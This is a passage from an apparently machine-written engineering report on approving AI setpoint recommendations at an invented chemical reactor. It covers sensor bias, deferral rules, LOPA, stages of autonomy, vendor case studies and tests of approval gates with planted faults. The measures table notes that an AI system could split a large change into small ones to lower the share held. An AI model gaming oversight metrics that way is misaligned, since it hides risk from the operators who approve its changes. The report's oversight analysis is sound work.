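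| Allowance | Remaining margin | Expiry time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 °C | 69 minutes |
| 1 °C swing | 7 °C | 52 minutes |
| 1 °C swing and a thermometer reading 3 °C low | 4 °C | 15 minutes |
| 1 °C swing and a thermometer reading 5 °C low | 2 °C | 2 minutes |

The calculation also assumes that the model's errors are random and partly cancel. Errors that are always in the same direction accumulate faster. If the cooling water warms steadily and the reactor gains 0.2 °C a minute, that alone adds 8 °C in 40 minutes. An exothermic reactor also releases heat faster as it gets hotter. If this makes any temperature error grow by 2% a minute, the 69 minutes shrink to about 32.

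Finally, the operator needs time to act before the margin is gone. If bringing the reactor to a safe state takes 15 minutes, the 52 minutes become 37. With a possible 3 °C error, no time is left, so the operator has to bring the reactor to a safe state before the technician removes the thermometer.

Parking solves this problem for less than $500. At 145 °C the reactor is nominally 13 °C below its limit. Subtracting 5 °C for the thermometer and 1 °C for the swing leaves 7 °C, which gives 52 minutes. That is enough for a 30-minute test and a 15-minute reserve for action. The gate should display the countdown and automatically start the move to the safe state when only the reserve is left.

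The trip must keep working throughout. If it takes its signal from the same probe, removing the probe disables the trip, so the operator should shut the reactor down first.

### A fallback that reads the same biased sensor

Suppose the thermometer stays in service with an error b of −5 °C. Integral action brings the reading, which is the true temperature T plus b, to the setpoint r, so

T = r − b = 150 + 5 = 155 °C

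This equation doesn't depend on which controller is in use. An AI system, a model predictive controller and a thoroughly verified PID loop would all hold the reactor at 155 °C. Switching between them would protect the reactor from a bad setpoint or a software fault, but not from an error in the thermometer's reading.

The Simplex decision module has the same weakness. In the earlier example, it had to switch by 155.5 °C. With this thermometer, a reading of 155.5 °C means the reactor is already at 160.5 °C, 2.5 °C over the limit. Engineers could lower the threshold to 150.5 °C to allow for the error, but the reactor's ordinary 1 °C swings around 150 °C would then keep triggering the switch.

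Sha and colleagues' 1995 report assumes that the controllers can observe the plant's state. *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) says that Simplex mainly protects against faults in the controller and its software and does not address falsified sensor data. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that separating the controllers does not make them independent, so engineers also have to examine the sensors, power supplies, processors and communication links they share. Using a different algorithm in the second controller helps with design errors but not with a faulty probe, which requires a different way of sensing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensing to reduce the number of failures that affect both controllers.

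*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* shows how a fallback can correct a faulty sensor using evidence from outside that sensor. In simulations, the current sensor developed an error of 2 amperes in one test and −4 amperes in another. The controller estimated the error by comparing the reading with the value implied by the control signal and supply voltage. It then subtracted this estimate from the reading, and the true current returned to its target. The method worked only once the equipment had settled, and the tests set 0.5 amperes as the smallest error to correct. It also depends on a reference from a time when the sensor was accurate, so it could miss an error present from the start.

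The reactor's equivalent is the heat balance or a temporary reference thermometer in the outlet pipe. Either could feed the fallback controller directly, so that switching controllers changes the source of the temperature reading as well as the algorithm. Until one of them is in place, a lower setpoint is the safer fallback, because the true temperature is 150 °C when the faulty thermometer reads 145 °C, whichever controller is in use.

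## Weighing the cost of waiting against the risk of hidden bias

While the reactor stays at 150 °C, the company gives up the $400 an hour that a 154 °C setpoint might earn. Whether a check is worth that cost depends on how likely the change is to do harm, how likely the check is to catch the problem, and how large the loss would be. A short rule combines these quantities, but one of them is very hard to measure.

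### From Chow's rule to a rule for holding

The rule comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a recognition system should decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate the rule as abstaining whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. The queue rule from Saketos and colleagues is a version in which the cost of abstaining grows with the backlog. That cost can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A plant needs that flexibility because delaying some changes does more harm than delaying others.

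Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, regardless of what happens next. In a plant, a reviewer then checks the recommendation and may get it wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced "learning to defer", which counts the reviewer's mistakes as well as the model's. They prove that it reduces to the older approach when the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, also allow for a penalty for consulting the reviewer, on top of the reviewer's errors. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, state that asking an expert is then worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than that penalty.

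To apply this to a held recommendation, let p be the probability that hidden bias makes the change cause a loss, d the probability that the check catches the bias, and L the size of the loss. L covers only the extra harm from raising the setpoint, not any harm the faulty thermometer would have caused at 150 °C.

Suppose L is $2 million for the reactor. The check takes half an hour, which costs $200 of the $3,200 gain, and the reviewer's time costs $60. The reviewer also wrongly refuses a fraction f of sound changes.

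| Situation | Probability | Result of applying at once | Result of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound change, approved | (1 − p) × (1 − f) | $3,200 | $2,940 |
| Sound change, wrongly refused | (1 − p) × f | $3,200 | −$60 |
| Harmful change, caught | p × d | −$2,000,000 | −$60 |
| Harmful change, missed | p × (1 − d) | −$2,000,000 | −$2,000,060 |

Let R be the cost of review, W the gain lost by waiting and G the gain from applying the change at once. Multiplying each difference by its probability and adding them up shows that holding pays when

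p × d × L > R + (1 − p) × [W + f × (G − W)]

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, and the rule becomes

p × d × L > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrongly refused gains

### The break-even point for the reactor

If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of sound changes, the company loses 5% of the remaining $3,000 on average, or $150. A hold therefore costs $60 + $200 + $150 = $410. The heat-balance check with its three-sigma alarm catches a 5 °C thermometer error 56% of the time, so d × L is 0.56 × $2 million = $1.12 million. Holding pays when p exceeds 410 ÷ 1,120,000, or about 0.00037, which is roughly one harmful recommendation in 2,700. The small-p approximation changes this threshold by 0.03%.

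The gate can also refuse the change, which brings no gain and adds no risk. Holding is better than refusing only while the gains from approved changes outweigh the losses from missed ones. With the three-sigma alarm, that is true up to a p of about 0.0032. The gate should therefore apply the change when p is below 0.00037, hold it when p is between 0.00037 and 0.0032, and refuse it when p is higher.

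The same arithmetic can set the alarm limit. A stricter limit catches more bias but leads to more sound changes being refused. The alarm causes very few of the 5% wrongful refusals, and the rest come from other doubts, such as an odd-looking feed analysis.

| Largest disagreement allowed between thermometer and heat balance | Bias caught (d) | Sound changes refused (f) | Cost of a hold | Holding beats applying when p is above | Holding beats refusing when p is below |
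|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.74 °C (three-sigma) | 56% | 5% | $410 | 0.00037 | 0.0032 |
| 3.16 °C (two-sigma) | 88% | 10% | $560 | 0.00032 | 0.011 |
| 1.3 °C | 99% | 25% | $1,010 | 0.00051 | 0.098 |

The three-sigma limit is never the best of the three. The two-sigma limit does better whenever p is high enough to justify a hold, and when p is above about 0.002, the 1.3 °C limit does better than both.

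The best choice also changes as the feed runs out. With two hours left, the gain is only $800, and a half-hour wait loses a quarter of it. With the three-sigma alarm, holding is then best only when p is between about 0.00026 and 0.00058. Outside that range, the gate should decide at once.

### Checks that add cost but no protection

If a check shares the bias, d is zero, so the left side of the rule is zero and no value of p makes the hold worthwhile. A simulator started from the faulty reading shares the bias, as does a second language model that reads the same log. The company still pays for the delay and the review, and it may become less careful elsewhere because it believes it has a safeguard.

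Without a useful check, the gate should apply the change if p is below about 0.0016, where the $3,200 gain equals the expected loss, and otherwise refuse it and keep the current setpoint. Madras and colleagues give a medical example in which a model is poor at recognizing an unpigmented form of skin cancer and the doctor is even worse, and they conclude that the model may as well make the prediction. A plant whose model and reviewer are both unreliable can instead leave its setpoint unchanged.

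A check with a predictable error is more useful than its raw accuracy suggests. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast that always runs too warm but follows the daily changes well, so it becomes useful once someone subtracts the constant error. The reactor's heat balance has a similar constant error of 1.2 °C. If a technician removed it with a reference thermometer, the three-sigma alarm would catch a 5 °C bias about 97% of the time instead of 56%, and the break-even p would fall from 0.00037 to 0.00021.

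Human reviewers also vary, so d and f are not fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. A similar change at the reactor would add 11 percentage points to the rate of wrongful refusals, raise the cost of a hold from $410 to $740 and nearly double the break-even p. The paper proposes considering a reviewer's recent results before sending them a case, which improved accuracy in tests with simulated reviewers. To use this method, a plant would need to find out soon after each decision whether it had been right, and for hidden bias it usually doesn't.

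### Why p is hard to know

In Chow's setting, the risk of error comes from the system's own probabilities. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, say a model may abstain because a case is ambiguous or because it is unlike the training data. They name broken sensors as one source of unfamiliar data, but a biased thermometer inside a control loop still reads its usual 150 °C. The case looks clear and familiar, so the AI system's confidence is almost useless for estimating p.

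The company could instead count accidents. If each of n independent recommendations has a probability p of causing the loss, the probability of no loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p after n recommendations without an accident, which is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the bound below 0.00037, the company needs about 8,200 accident-free recommendations.

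Applying 8,200 recommendations at one per eight-hour feed would take seven and a half years. The company would also have to apply them all without holding any for approval, because a check that prevents accidents hides how often they would happen without it. By the end, the feeds, the catalyst and probably the AI system would have changed.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the recommendations are not independent. The same thermometer serves every feed, and if it is accurate on Monday it is probably accurate on Tuesday. If a technician calibrates it every three months, seven and a half years contain only 30 calibration periods. Counting each period as one independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on the chance of a harmful episode in any one period, so a long accident-free record does not rule out a serious problem.

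Estimating p in parts is better. Suppose 2 of the company's last 400 thermometer calibrations found an instrument reading more than 4 °C low, and engineers estimate a 10% chance that a feed run with such an error ends in the $2 million loss. Towards the end of a calibration period, p is then about 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, and the first move to 154 °C is worth holding.

Two cases out of 400 are too few to estimate p precisely. The 95% interval for the share of bad thermometers runs from 0.06% to 1.8%, which puts p anywhere between 0.00006 and 0.0018. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for Chow's rule that precision matters only near the threshold, but here the interval includes the threshold. Holding is still the cheaper mistake, at least for the first such change. If p is 0.00006, an unnecessary hold wastes about $340, whereas if p is 0.0018,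 applying the change at once costs about $1,600 more on average than holding it.

Later recommendations call for a lower p, because each feed that runs at 154 °C without harm is some evidence that this particular thermometer is sound. If the thermometer read 5 °C low, each feed would have a 10% chance of loss, and the chance of getting through 22 feeds without one would be only about one in ten. After 22 uneventful feeds, p has dropped to about 0.00005, unless a new fault has developed.

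The yearly totals support the same conclusion. With four calibrations a year and a 0.5% chance of finding a harmful error at each, the company can expect about 0.02 harmful episodes a year. If it replaces the thermometer after a loss, each episode can cause only one loss. The expected loss is therefore at most 0.02 × $2 million = $40,000 a year, while holding all 1,095 recommendations would cost about $450,000. Holds make sense when something has changed, such as the first move to a higher temperature or a new disagreement between instruments. For routine changes, the company would do better to spend the money on a second thermometer.

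A plant can improve the estimate by auditing recommendations at random, without holding all of them. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in training software to choose among experts, where consulting every expert on every example is expensive. Its method consults an expert with a known probability and weights the result by one divided by that probability, which keeps the average unbiased. The method matched the accuracy of full consultation with fewer than 40% of the queries. A plant could check one in 20 routine recommendations, chosen at random, against a reference thermometer and count each fault it found 20 times. For the reactor, the audits should cover different instruments and calibration periods, since 20 checks of one thermometer in one week provide little more information than one check.

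### What optimization earns and what accidents cost

The $400 an hour is an estimate too, and it usually comes from the same model that recommended the change. If the true gain were $200 an hour, a hold would cost $235 instead of $410 and would be worthwhile at a p of 0.00021. A company that overestimates its gains will therefore apply too many changes without checking them.

Public evidence on these gains often depends on who measured them and what they compared. Luo and colleagues, for example, measured the energy savings of a controller they had built. In Alhazmi's simulations, full conventional control produced about 49% more than the basic loops, mostly because it avoided the trips that occurred under those loops. Neither that figure nor the dollar savings in the OperAItor study shows what a slightly better setpoint would earn in a plant that already runs well. Real-time optimization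 is rare, which may mean that its benefits do not always justify the upkeep.

Accident costs vary far more. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects reports from sites that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals. According to SAFTENG's *EPA's estimated costs of chemical accidents with off-site impacts*, the agency put average damage at $265.8 million a year on site and $8.9 million off site. The on-site figure covers only property damage, deaths and injuries, not lost production.

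*EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), from the advocacy group Environmental Protection Network, cites EPA's count of 335 accidents with effects beyond the site between 2014 and 2023, about 27% of all reportable accidents. That implies roughly 124 reportable accidents a year and, using SAFTENG's damage estimate, an average cost of about $2 million each. SAFTENG does not say which years its estimate covers, so this average is only an order of magnitude, but it suggests that the reactor's L is reasonable for a reportable accident.

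A single accident can cause far more damage than the yearly average. A 2019 explosion at Port Neches, Texas, forced 50,000 people to evacuate and caused $153 million of off-site property damage, according to The New Lede's *EPA moves to limit frequent chemical accidents* (2024). That is 17 times EPA's estimate of off-site damage in an average year.

*100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025*, by the insurance broker Marsh, lists accidents that caused about $55 billion of property damage in total, an average of $550 million each. These figures exclude business interruption, which Marsh says has historically cost about three times as much as property damage in insurance claims. Marsh selected the accidents for their size, so they show how large L can be but can't be used to estimate p.

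| Loss | Basis | A hold costing $410 pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | One plant stop, as Vyas and Mercangöz assume | About 0.04 |
| $2 million | The reactor example | 0.00037 |
| $550 million | Average of Marsh's 100 largest losses | 0.0000013 |

A small chance of an extreme loss can account for most of the average loss. If one in 100 of the reactor's $2 million accidents grew into a $550 million one, the average loss would be about $7.5 million, and holding would be worthwhile at a p of about 0.0001. Engineers who estimate L from the accidents they remember will probably set it too low.

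Marsh found that natural catastrophes started 16% of the largest losses in refining, petrochemicals and other processing and distribution. The rest divide fairly evenly between mechanical failures and other failures of integrity, which Marsh often links to plants drifting outside their intended operating conditions. A setpoint raised on a false reading fits this pattern. Process control was among the safeguards that failed, but less often than inspection or engineering standards, so a company with a backlog of overdue inspections may reduce its risk more by clearing the backlog than by refining its approval gate for AI recommendations.

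### Putting safety limits first

So far, the calculation has treated a $2 million accident as equivalent to 625 lost gains of $3,200. Many safety specialists would object if the accident could kill someone. They think a company should first decide how much risk is acceptable, and consider money only when choosing among the options that meet that limit.

Franc and colleagues analyse a similar choice. They note that errors and refusals are hard to compare when they are measured in different units, such as injuries and dollars. One alternative is to limit the average risk of the answers the system gives and let it answer as many cases as possible within that limit. They prove that the best strategy, like Chow's, accepts cases below some level of risk and rejects those above it. Both approaches can therefore use the same gate with different thresholds.

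However, a limit on average risk can let a dangerous change through. Suppose the company requires an average p of no more than 0.0001. Nine recommendations with a p of 0.00005 and one with a p of 0.0005 average 0.000095, so all ten would pass, although the last has five times the permitted average. A plant should set its limit for each hazard, so that many harmless changes cannot offset a dangerous one.

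Regulators have published limits of this kind. HSE has long treated a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for a member of the public. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the employer must reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so safety counts for more than money. If the company weighted the harm by a factor of 10, for example, the reactor's break-even p would fall from 0.00037 to 0.000037.

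Some also object to putting any price on these accidents. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, describes how one analyst asked EPA to assess its chemical accident rule without calculating net benefits. The analyst wanted the agency to describe in words the harms that have no market price, and to find a better way to account for rare disasters. This objection is strongest where the people at risk don't share the gains, as with the reactor, whose owner receives the $400 an hour while the neighbours would have to evacuate in an accident.

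Supporters of expected cost can fairly reply that a limit gives no guidance once a plant has met it, and that money spent on a useless hold cannot go toward a better trip. A limit also depends on uncertain frequencies, just as the cost rule depends on p.

### Testing both views on the reactor

The cost rule would apply every change with a p just below 0.00037. If the plant made 1,095 such changes a year and their risks were independent, it could expect 0.4 accidents a year, or one every two and a half years. The changes would earn $3.5 million a year and cause about $0.8 million of losses, so on money alone they would be a good bargain. But if one accident in 100 killed a worker, and four shifts shared the risk equally, each worker would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 from this hazard alone, which is at HSE's limit.

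Chemical companies commonly use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to check such cases. LOPA follows one accident scenario from cause to consequence:

1. Estimate how often the initial fault occurs each year.
2. Multiply by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails when needed.
3. Multiply by the probability that the accident then causes the harm in question.
4. Compare the result with the company's limit for that scenario.

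LOPA counts faults per year instead of recommendations, so one bad thermometer counts once even if it affects a thousand recommendations. For the reactor, the initial fault is a thermometer reading more than 4 °C low while the AI system raises the setpoint, which happens about 0.02 times a year. Suppose the trip has its own thermometer and fails once in 100 demands, and a runaway reaction after a failed trip has a 50% chance of killing someone. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0001 deaths a year. If the company's limit for one scenario is 0.00001, the risk is ten times the limit.

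The next table adds a hold. It assumes that the gate holds every change above 152 °C and the first alarm takes the thermometer out of use until a technician repairs it.

| Arrangement | Deaths a year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apply at once | 0.0001 | 10 times too high |
| Hold, 4.74 °C limit | 0.000044 | 4.4 times too high |
| Hold, 3.16 °C limit | 0.000012 | 1.2 times too high |
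| Hold, 1.3 °C limit | 0.00001 | Just meets it |

In the last row, the check counts as only a tenfold reduction, although it misses just 1% of harmful errors, because LOPA practice is usually cautious about crediting checks that depend on people. By the same convention, a measure that fails more than one time in ten does not count as a protection layer, which rules out the first two holds before the multiplication. A hold can therefore be well worth its $410 under the cost rule without contributing anything a safety assessor would accept.

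A strict assessor might give the 1.3 °C check no credit either. HSE does not let companies count the control system as protection against its own failures, and the gate is normally part of that system. The company would then have to improve the trip or keep the setpoint at or below 152 °C.

The result depends heavily on the trip having a separate thermometer. If the trip reads the same faulty probe as the controller, it may not act in time, and it gets no credit in LOPA. The estimate then rises to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 deaths a year, a thousand times the limit. Even a check that caught 99% of errors would leave the risk ten times too high. In that case, the gate should refuse 154 °C regardless of the cost rule until the trip has its own thermometer.

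## Moving from advice to automatic action, and back

The invented reactor's gate automatically applies setpoints up to 152 °C and holds anything higher for a person to approve. The company can raise this threshold as evidence about the AI system accumulates, and should lower it when that evidence no longer applies.

### Four stages of authority

| Stage | What happens to a recommendation | Evidence for moving up | What sends the system back a stage |
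|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running unseen | Software logs it, and operators never see it | Forecasts are accurate on all the usual feeds, and few recommendations break the fixed rules | (No earlier stage) |
| 2. Advice | An operator reads it and enters the change by hand | The changes had the predicted effects and a measurable gain | A model update, or forecasts that stop matching the plant |
| 3. Action after approval | Software writes the setpoint once a person approves | The software catches planted faults without a person's help, and no unsafe change has come to light | Reviewers miss planted faults or approve without reading |
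| 4. Action alone within bounds | The gate applies it if it falls in an approved range | The same evidence, for a wider range | A new feed, a replaced sensor, an overdue calibration, or a planted fault that the software missed |

The second and third stages are advisory mode, and the fourth is closed-loop mode. An AI system can be at more than one stage at once. The reactor's AI system is at the fourth stage up to 152 °C and at the third above that.

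Running the AI system unseen carries almost no risk, but nobody applies its recommendations, so their effects can't be observed. Software can compare the system's forecast for the current setpoint with what then happened. It can also check cases where an operator made nearly the same change as the system recommended, although operators choose those moments for their own reasons. The predicted $400 an hour therefore stays largely untested until the second stage.

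The third stage saves the operator some typing but makes careless approval easier. Honeywell's process-control software includes tools of this kind, according to Control Global's *AI reduces time-to-value in advanced process control*. One calculates targets for several advanced controllers and passes them down after the operator validates them. Another lets the operator change a proposed limit of 250 to 240 before accepting it. A plant should log such edits, because frequent edits in the same direction suggest that the AI system doesn't account for something the operators know.

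How long each stage lasts should depend on how many feeds, seasons and calibration periods it covers. The number of recommendations is a poor substitute because, as the rule of three showed, thousands of recommendations that rely on one thermometer provide only a few independent tests.

### Going back a stage

A person should decide when the AI system moves from advice toward automatic action, but software should move it back without waiting for a meeting. The move back can be limited to certain operating conditions. For example, if the plant switches to a new feed, only setpoint changes made while it runs on that feed need approval.

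Replacing a sensor with a more accurate one makes new readings inconsistent with the training data. Suppose the reactor's old thermometer read 3 °C high, so the training records list a true temperature of 151 °C as 154 °C. With an accurate replacement, following a recommendation of 154 °C makes the reactor 3 °C hotter than it was in the records that seemed to support the recommendation.

When a model is updated, the simplest arrangement is to run the new version in the background while the old one continues to make the automatic changes. The gate's certified range of 150 to 152 °C remains safe whichever version proposes the changes, but the old version's record of gains and good forecasts doesn't carry over to the new one.

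Returning to the previous stage may not be enough after a missed planted fault, because that stage may rely on the same check. If the software overlooked a biased thermometer, sending changes to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer has evidence from another instrument. If the reviewer also overlooked the bias, the company should narrow the automatic range until operation within it is safe even with that error. For a possible 7 °C error, the reactor's range would end at 150 °C.

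Going back also takes up operators' time. In Alhazmi's small pilot, operators ran the plant more than half the time under a stricter gate, so a company that reassigns its operators after reaching the fourth stage may be unable to go back.

### Plants that have been through these stages

Google moved its data-centre cooling from advice to direct control in about two years. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators had carried out the AI system's recommendations themselves since 2016. The operators learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018, the system was sending commands every five minutes.

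Google's eight safeguards included local controls at each site that checked every command against their own limits. If the AI system broke a constraint, control passed smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. Google also gave up some savings by restricting the system to a narrower range than it might have used, which it planned to widen later. This account is eight years old, so it is useful as history but not as a guide to what Google does now.

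ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, took a similar path with AI from the control supplier Yokogawa. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports a 2026 talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. Operators of one purification tower had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this task because its conventional controllers had not solved it.

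Engineers first trained the AI system on a simulator built from plant data. They sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its moves or see a clear energy benefit. Operators then spent six months reviewing its advice and entering the settings they accepted. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they had about 17,000 chances to compare the advice with their own judgement. The AI system began setting the valves itself only after this review, which gave it more direct control than changing setpoints would. It worked within fixed limits, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

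The first closed-loop test ran for 35 days in January and February 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023 after a trial of almost a year. According to Sakura, it has run for more than four years without model-related problems. Yokogawa adds that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. That is encouraging, but nobody could have known beforehand that the model would remain suitable, and a week of approvals after the restart would have added little work.

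Yokogawa has since sold the approach more widely. In October 2025, it announced that Aramco had commissioned several Yokogawa AI agents at a major gas facility. Its Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces the sale of AI functions as a standard part of its CENTUM control system from 19 November 2026. The launch doesn't show how many plants let those functions act alone.

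Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, has stayed at the advice stage. Evonik reported in November 2026 that its COMPAS system is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios, checked the underlying simulation against plant data, and trained fast AI models on the results. Operators receive a recommendation within seconds and make the final decision. When separating 1-butene from similar molecules, for example, plants traditionally use extra energy to keep a margin on product quality. COMPAS helps operators cut that margin, much as the 154 °C recommendation does at the reactor. The reported savings count against Mathur's view that advisory optimizers hardly ever pay, although Evonik's figures come from the initial applications and don't yet show that the savings last.

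Honeywell's system for the petrochemical company Borouge is at an earlier stage. The two companies announced their partnership in June 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais*, and tested the system in live production in Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) records that Borouge announced the end of this proof of concept on 7 January 2026. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product as Experion Cognition, planned to sell it from the third quarter, and said Borouge was still assessing whether to use it more widely. In November, Borouge International set a target of $100 million in value from AI and digital technology by 2027, according to TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026). That target covers the whole company, so it is not evidence that the Honeywell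 system has entered routine use.

Honeywell says Experion Cognition both makes recommendations and automates decisions, but doesn't specify which of these need approval. Approval time matters because, in several pilots, its predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. If a review takes 10 minutes on average, with the same spread as in the earlier queue example, a reviewer with no other cases waiting would finish within 5 minutes only 39% of the time. For such short warnings, a plant needs actions that someone has approved in advance.

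Honeywell's system for buildings, Forge Cognition, has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has not switched on the autonomous mode and expects to keep people in the loop for perhaps two to three years. At Nvidia's headquarters, where Honeywell tested the system, operators can mark whether they agree with how it classifies each alarm. Those marks measure trust well, but they measure accuracy only if the operators investigate the alarms.

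The table sets out what each company has achieved or expects. Every figure comes from a vendor or owner.

| System | Status | Authority | Stated gain | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling | Operating in 2018 | Acts alone within bounds | Cooling efficiency 12% better at launch and about 30% better after nine months | Owner |
| Yokogawa's AI at ENEOS | Operating | Acts alone within bounds | About 40% less steam than manual control | Owner and vendor |
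| Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS | Operating | Advice | About 6% less steam per unit of product and 8.8% less CO₂, with total savings of 9% to 18% hoped for | Owner |
| Honeywell's system at Borouge | Proof of concept completed | Recommendations and automated decisions | Potential for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and 15% lower operating costs | Owner and vendor |
| Forge Cognition at Nvidia | Launched, with autonomous mode off | Advice | Energy savings of nearly 10%, identified but not achieved | Vendor |

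The percentages have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The 40% at ENEOS is a share of the steam previously used to maintain the tower's liquid level, which may be a small part of the whole plant's consumption. Google compared its system with the data centres' performance before AI control. None of the figures isolates the benefit of moving from approval to automatic action. A plant could measure that by alternating the two modes weekly on similar feeds.

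Rob McGreevy, chief product officer at the industrial software company AVEVA, expects AI to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow, highly repetitive tasks. The ENEOS tower fits this forecast well. McGreevy's forecast appears in MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which AVEVA sponsored.

### Six measures to keep

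| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share held | Held recommendations ÷ all recommendations | It falls if the AI system splits one large change into several small ones |
| Time held | Median and longest time from proposal to decision | Expired requests disappear from the figures unless someone counts them |
| Gains lost | Hours waited × gain per hour, plus the full gain from sound changes that were refused or expired | The AI system's predicted gains may be too high |
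| Refusals later judged wrong | Wrong refusals ÷ refusals investigated | Engineers may investigate only the doubtful ones |
| Known faults caught | Planted faults caught ÷ planted faults | Obvious faults inflate the score |
| Unsafe changes admitted | Applied changes that later evidence shows were unsafe | The count is zero if nobody looks |

The last measure should include unsafe changes even if they did no harm. If a calibration shows that the reactor's thermometer reads 4 °C low, every move to 154 °C since the fault began was unsafe, because the true temperature could have reached 159 °C. If there were 60 such moves, the log should record 60 unsafe changes and one faulty thermometer.

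### Why a low refusal rate is ambiguous

A low refusal rate for the whole procedure, like a high approval rate for one reviewer, can reflect good recommendations or a weak check. Suppose the AI at each of two plants makes 10,000 recommendations, and the approval procedure refuses 2% of them.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations | 10 | 500 |
| Faulty and refused | 9 | 100 |
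| Sound but refused | 191 | 100 |
| Total refused | 200 | 200 |
| Faulty and applied | 1 | 400 |

Plant B applied 400 times as many faulty changes as Plant A, but managers at both plants see the same refusal rate. Deliberately introducing faults would reveal the difference. Out of 20 sensor biases introduced this way, Plant A would catch about 18 and Plant B about four.

The results also help to estimate how many real recommendations are faulty. If s is the faulty share, d the share of faults caught and f the share of sound recommendations refused, the refusal rate is

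r = s × d + (1 − s) × f, so s = (r − f) ÷ (d − f).

Planted faults are used to measure d, and ordinary cases without faults, mixed in among them, are used to measure f. For Plant B, d is 20% and f is about 1.05%, so s is 5%. The estimate of s is unreliable when r and f are nearly equal, as at Plant A, because a small error in f then changes it greatly.

To simulate a thermometer that has drifted 5 °C low, the test should leave the reading at the 150 °C setpoint and change the other measurements to what they would be at a true 155 °C. In the earlier heat balance, that means raising the heat carried away by the coolant from 390 to 420 kW. Simply subtracting 5 °C from the reading would make the bias too easy to spot, because the reading would no longer match the setpoint. In a real drift, the controller would bring the reading back to 150 °C.

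Engineers should make these changes in a copy of the data and feed it to a second copy of the AI system and gate, so that the real controllers and the trip keep their true readings. The biases should vary in size and include slow drifts. Engineers should count a bias separately if it affects every instrument equally, because no check could find it from the data, and missing it is not evidence of how well the check works.

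Testing individual reviewers takes up their time, but software can run hundreds of planted cases overnight. A plant can therefore test the software heavily and send fewer cases through the whole procedure, including the people.

### One month's log

Suppose a technician has fitted a new thermometer to the reactor, and the gate again applies changes up to 152 °C by itself. The production manager wants to extend this range to 154 °C. Before the month begins, the company sets three conditions:

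1. Reviewers approve at least 30 changes from 152 to 154 °C, and none proves unsafe.
2. Those changes produce a measurable gain.
3. The software alone catches all of 30 planted biases of 4 °C.

The third condition tests the software alone because nobody would review changes inside the wider range. Layers of protection analysis allows a check to miss at most one fault in ten. A check with that miss rate would catch all 30 faults only about 4% of the time.

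| Log entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommendations | 120 |
| Applied automatically, up to 152 °C | 72 |
| Refused by the fixed rules | 8 |
| Held, all for a move from 152 to 154 °C | 40, or 33% |
| Approved after a hold | 35, after 45 minutes on average |
| Refused by a reviewer | 3, of which 2 were later judged wrong |
| Expired overnight | 2, both sound |
| Gain from the extra 2 °C | $200 an hour predicted, $150 measured |
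| Unsafe changes found | 0, based on eight readings with a reference thermometer |
| Planted 4 °C biases caught by software and reviewers together | 10 of 10 |
| Planted 4 °C biases caught by software alone | 21 of 30 |

Waiting for approval cost 35 × 0.75 × $150, or about $3,900. The four sound changes that never went ahead lost eight hours each, or $4,800 in total. With $60 for each of the 38 reviews, the holds cost about $11,000.

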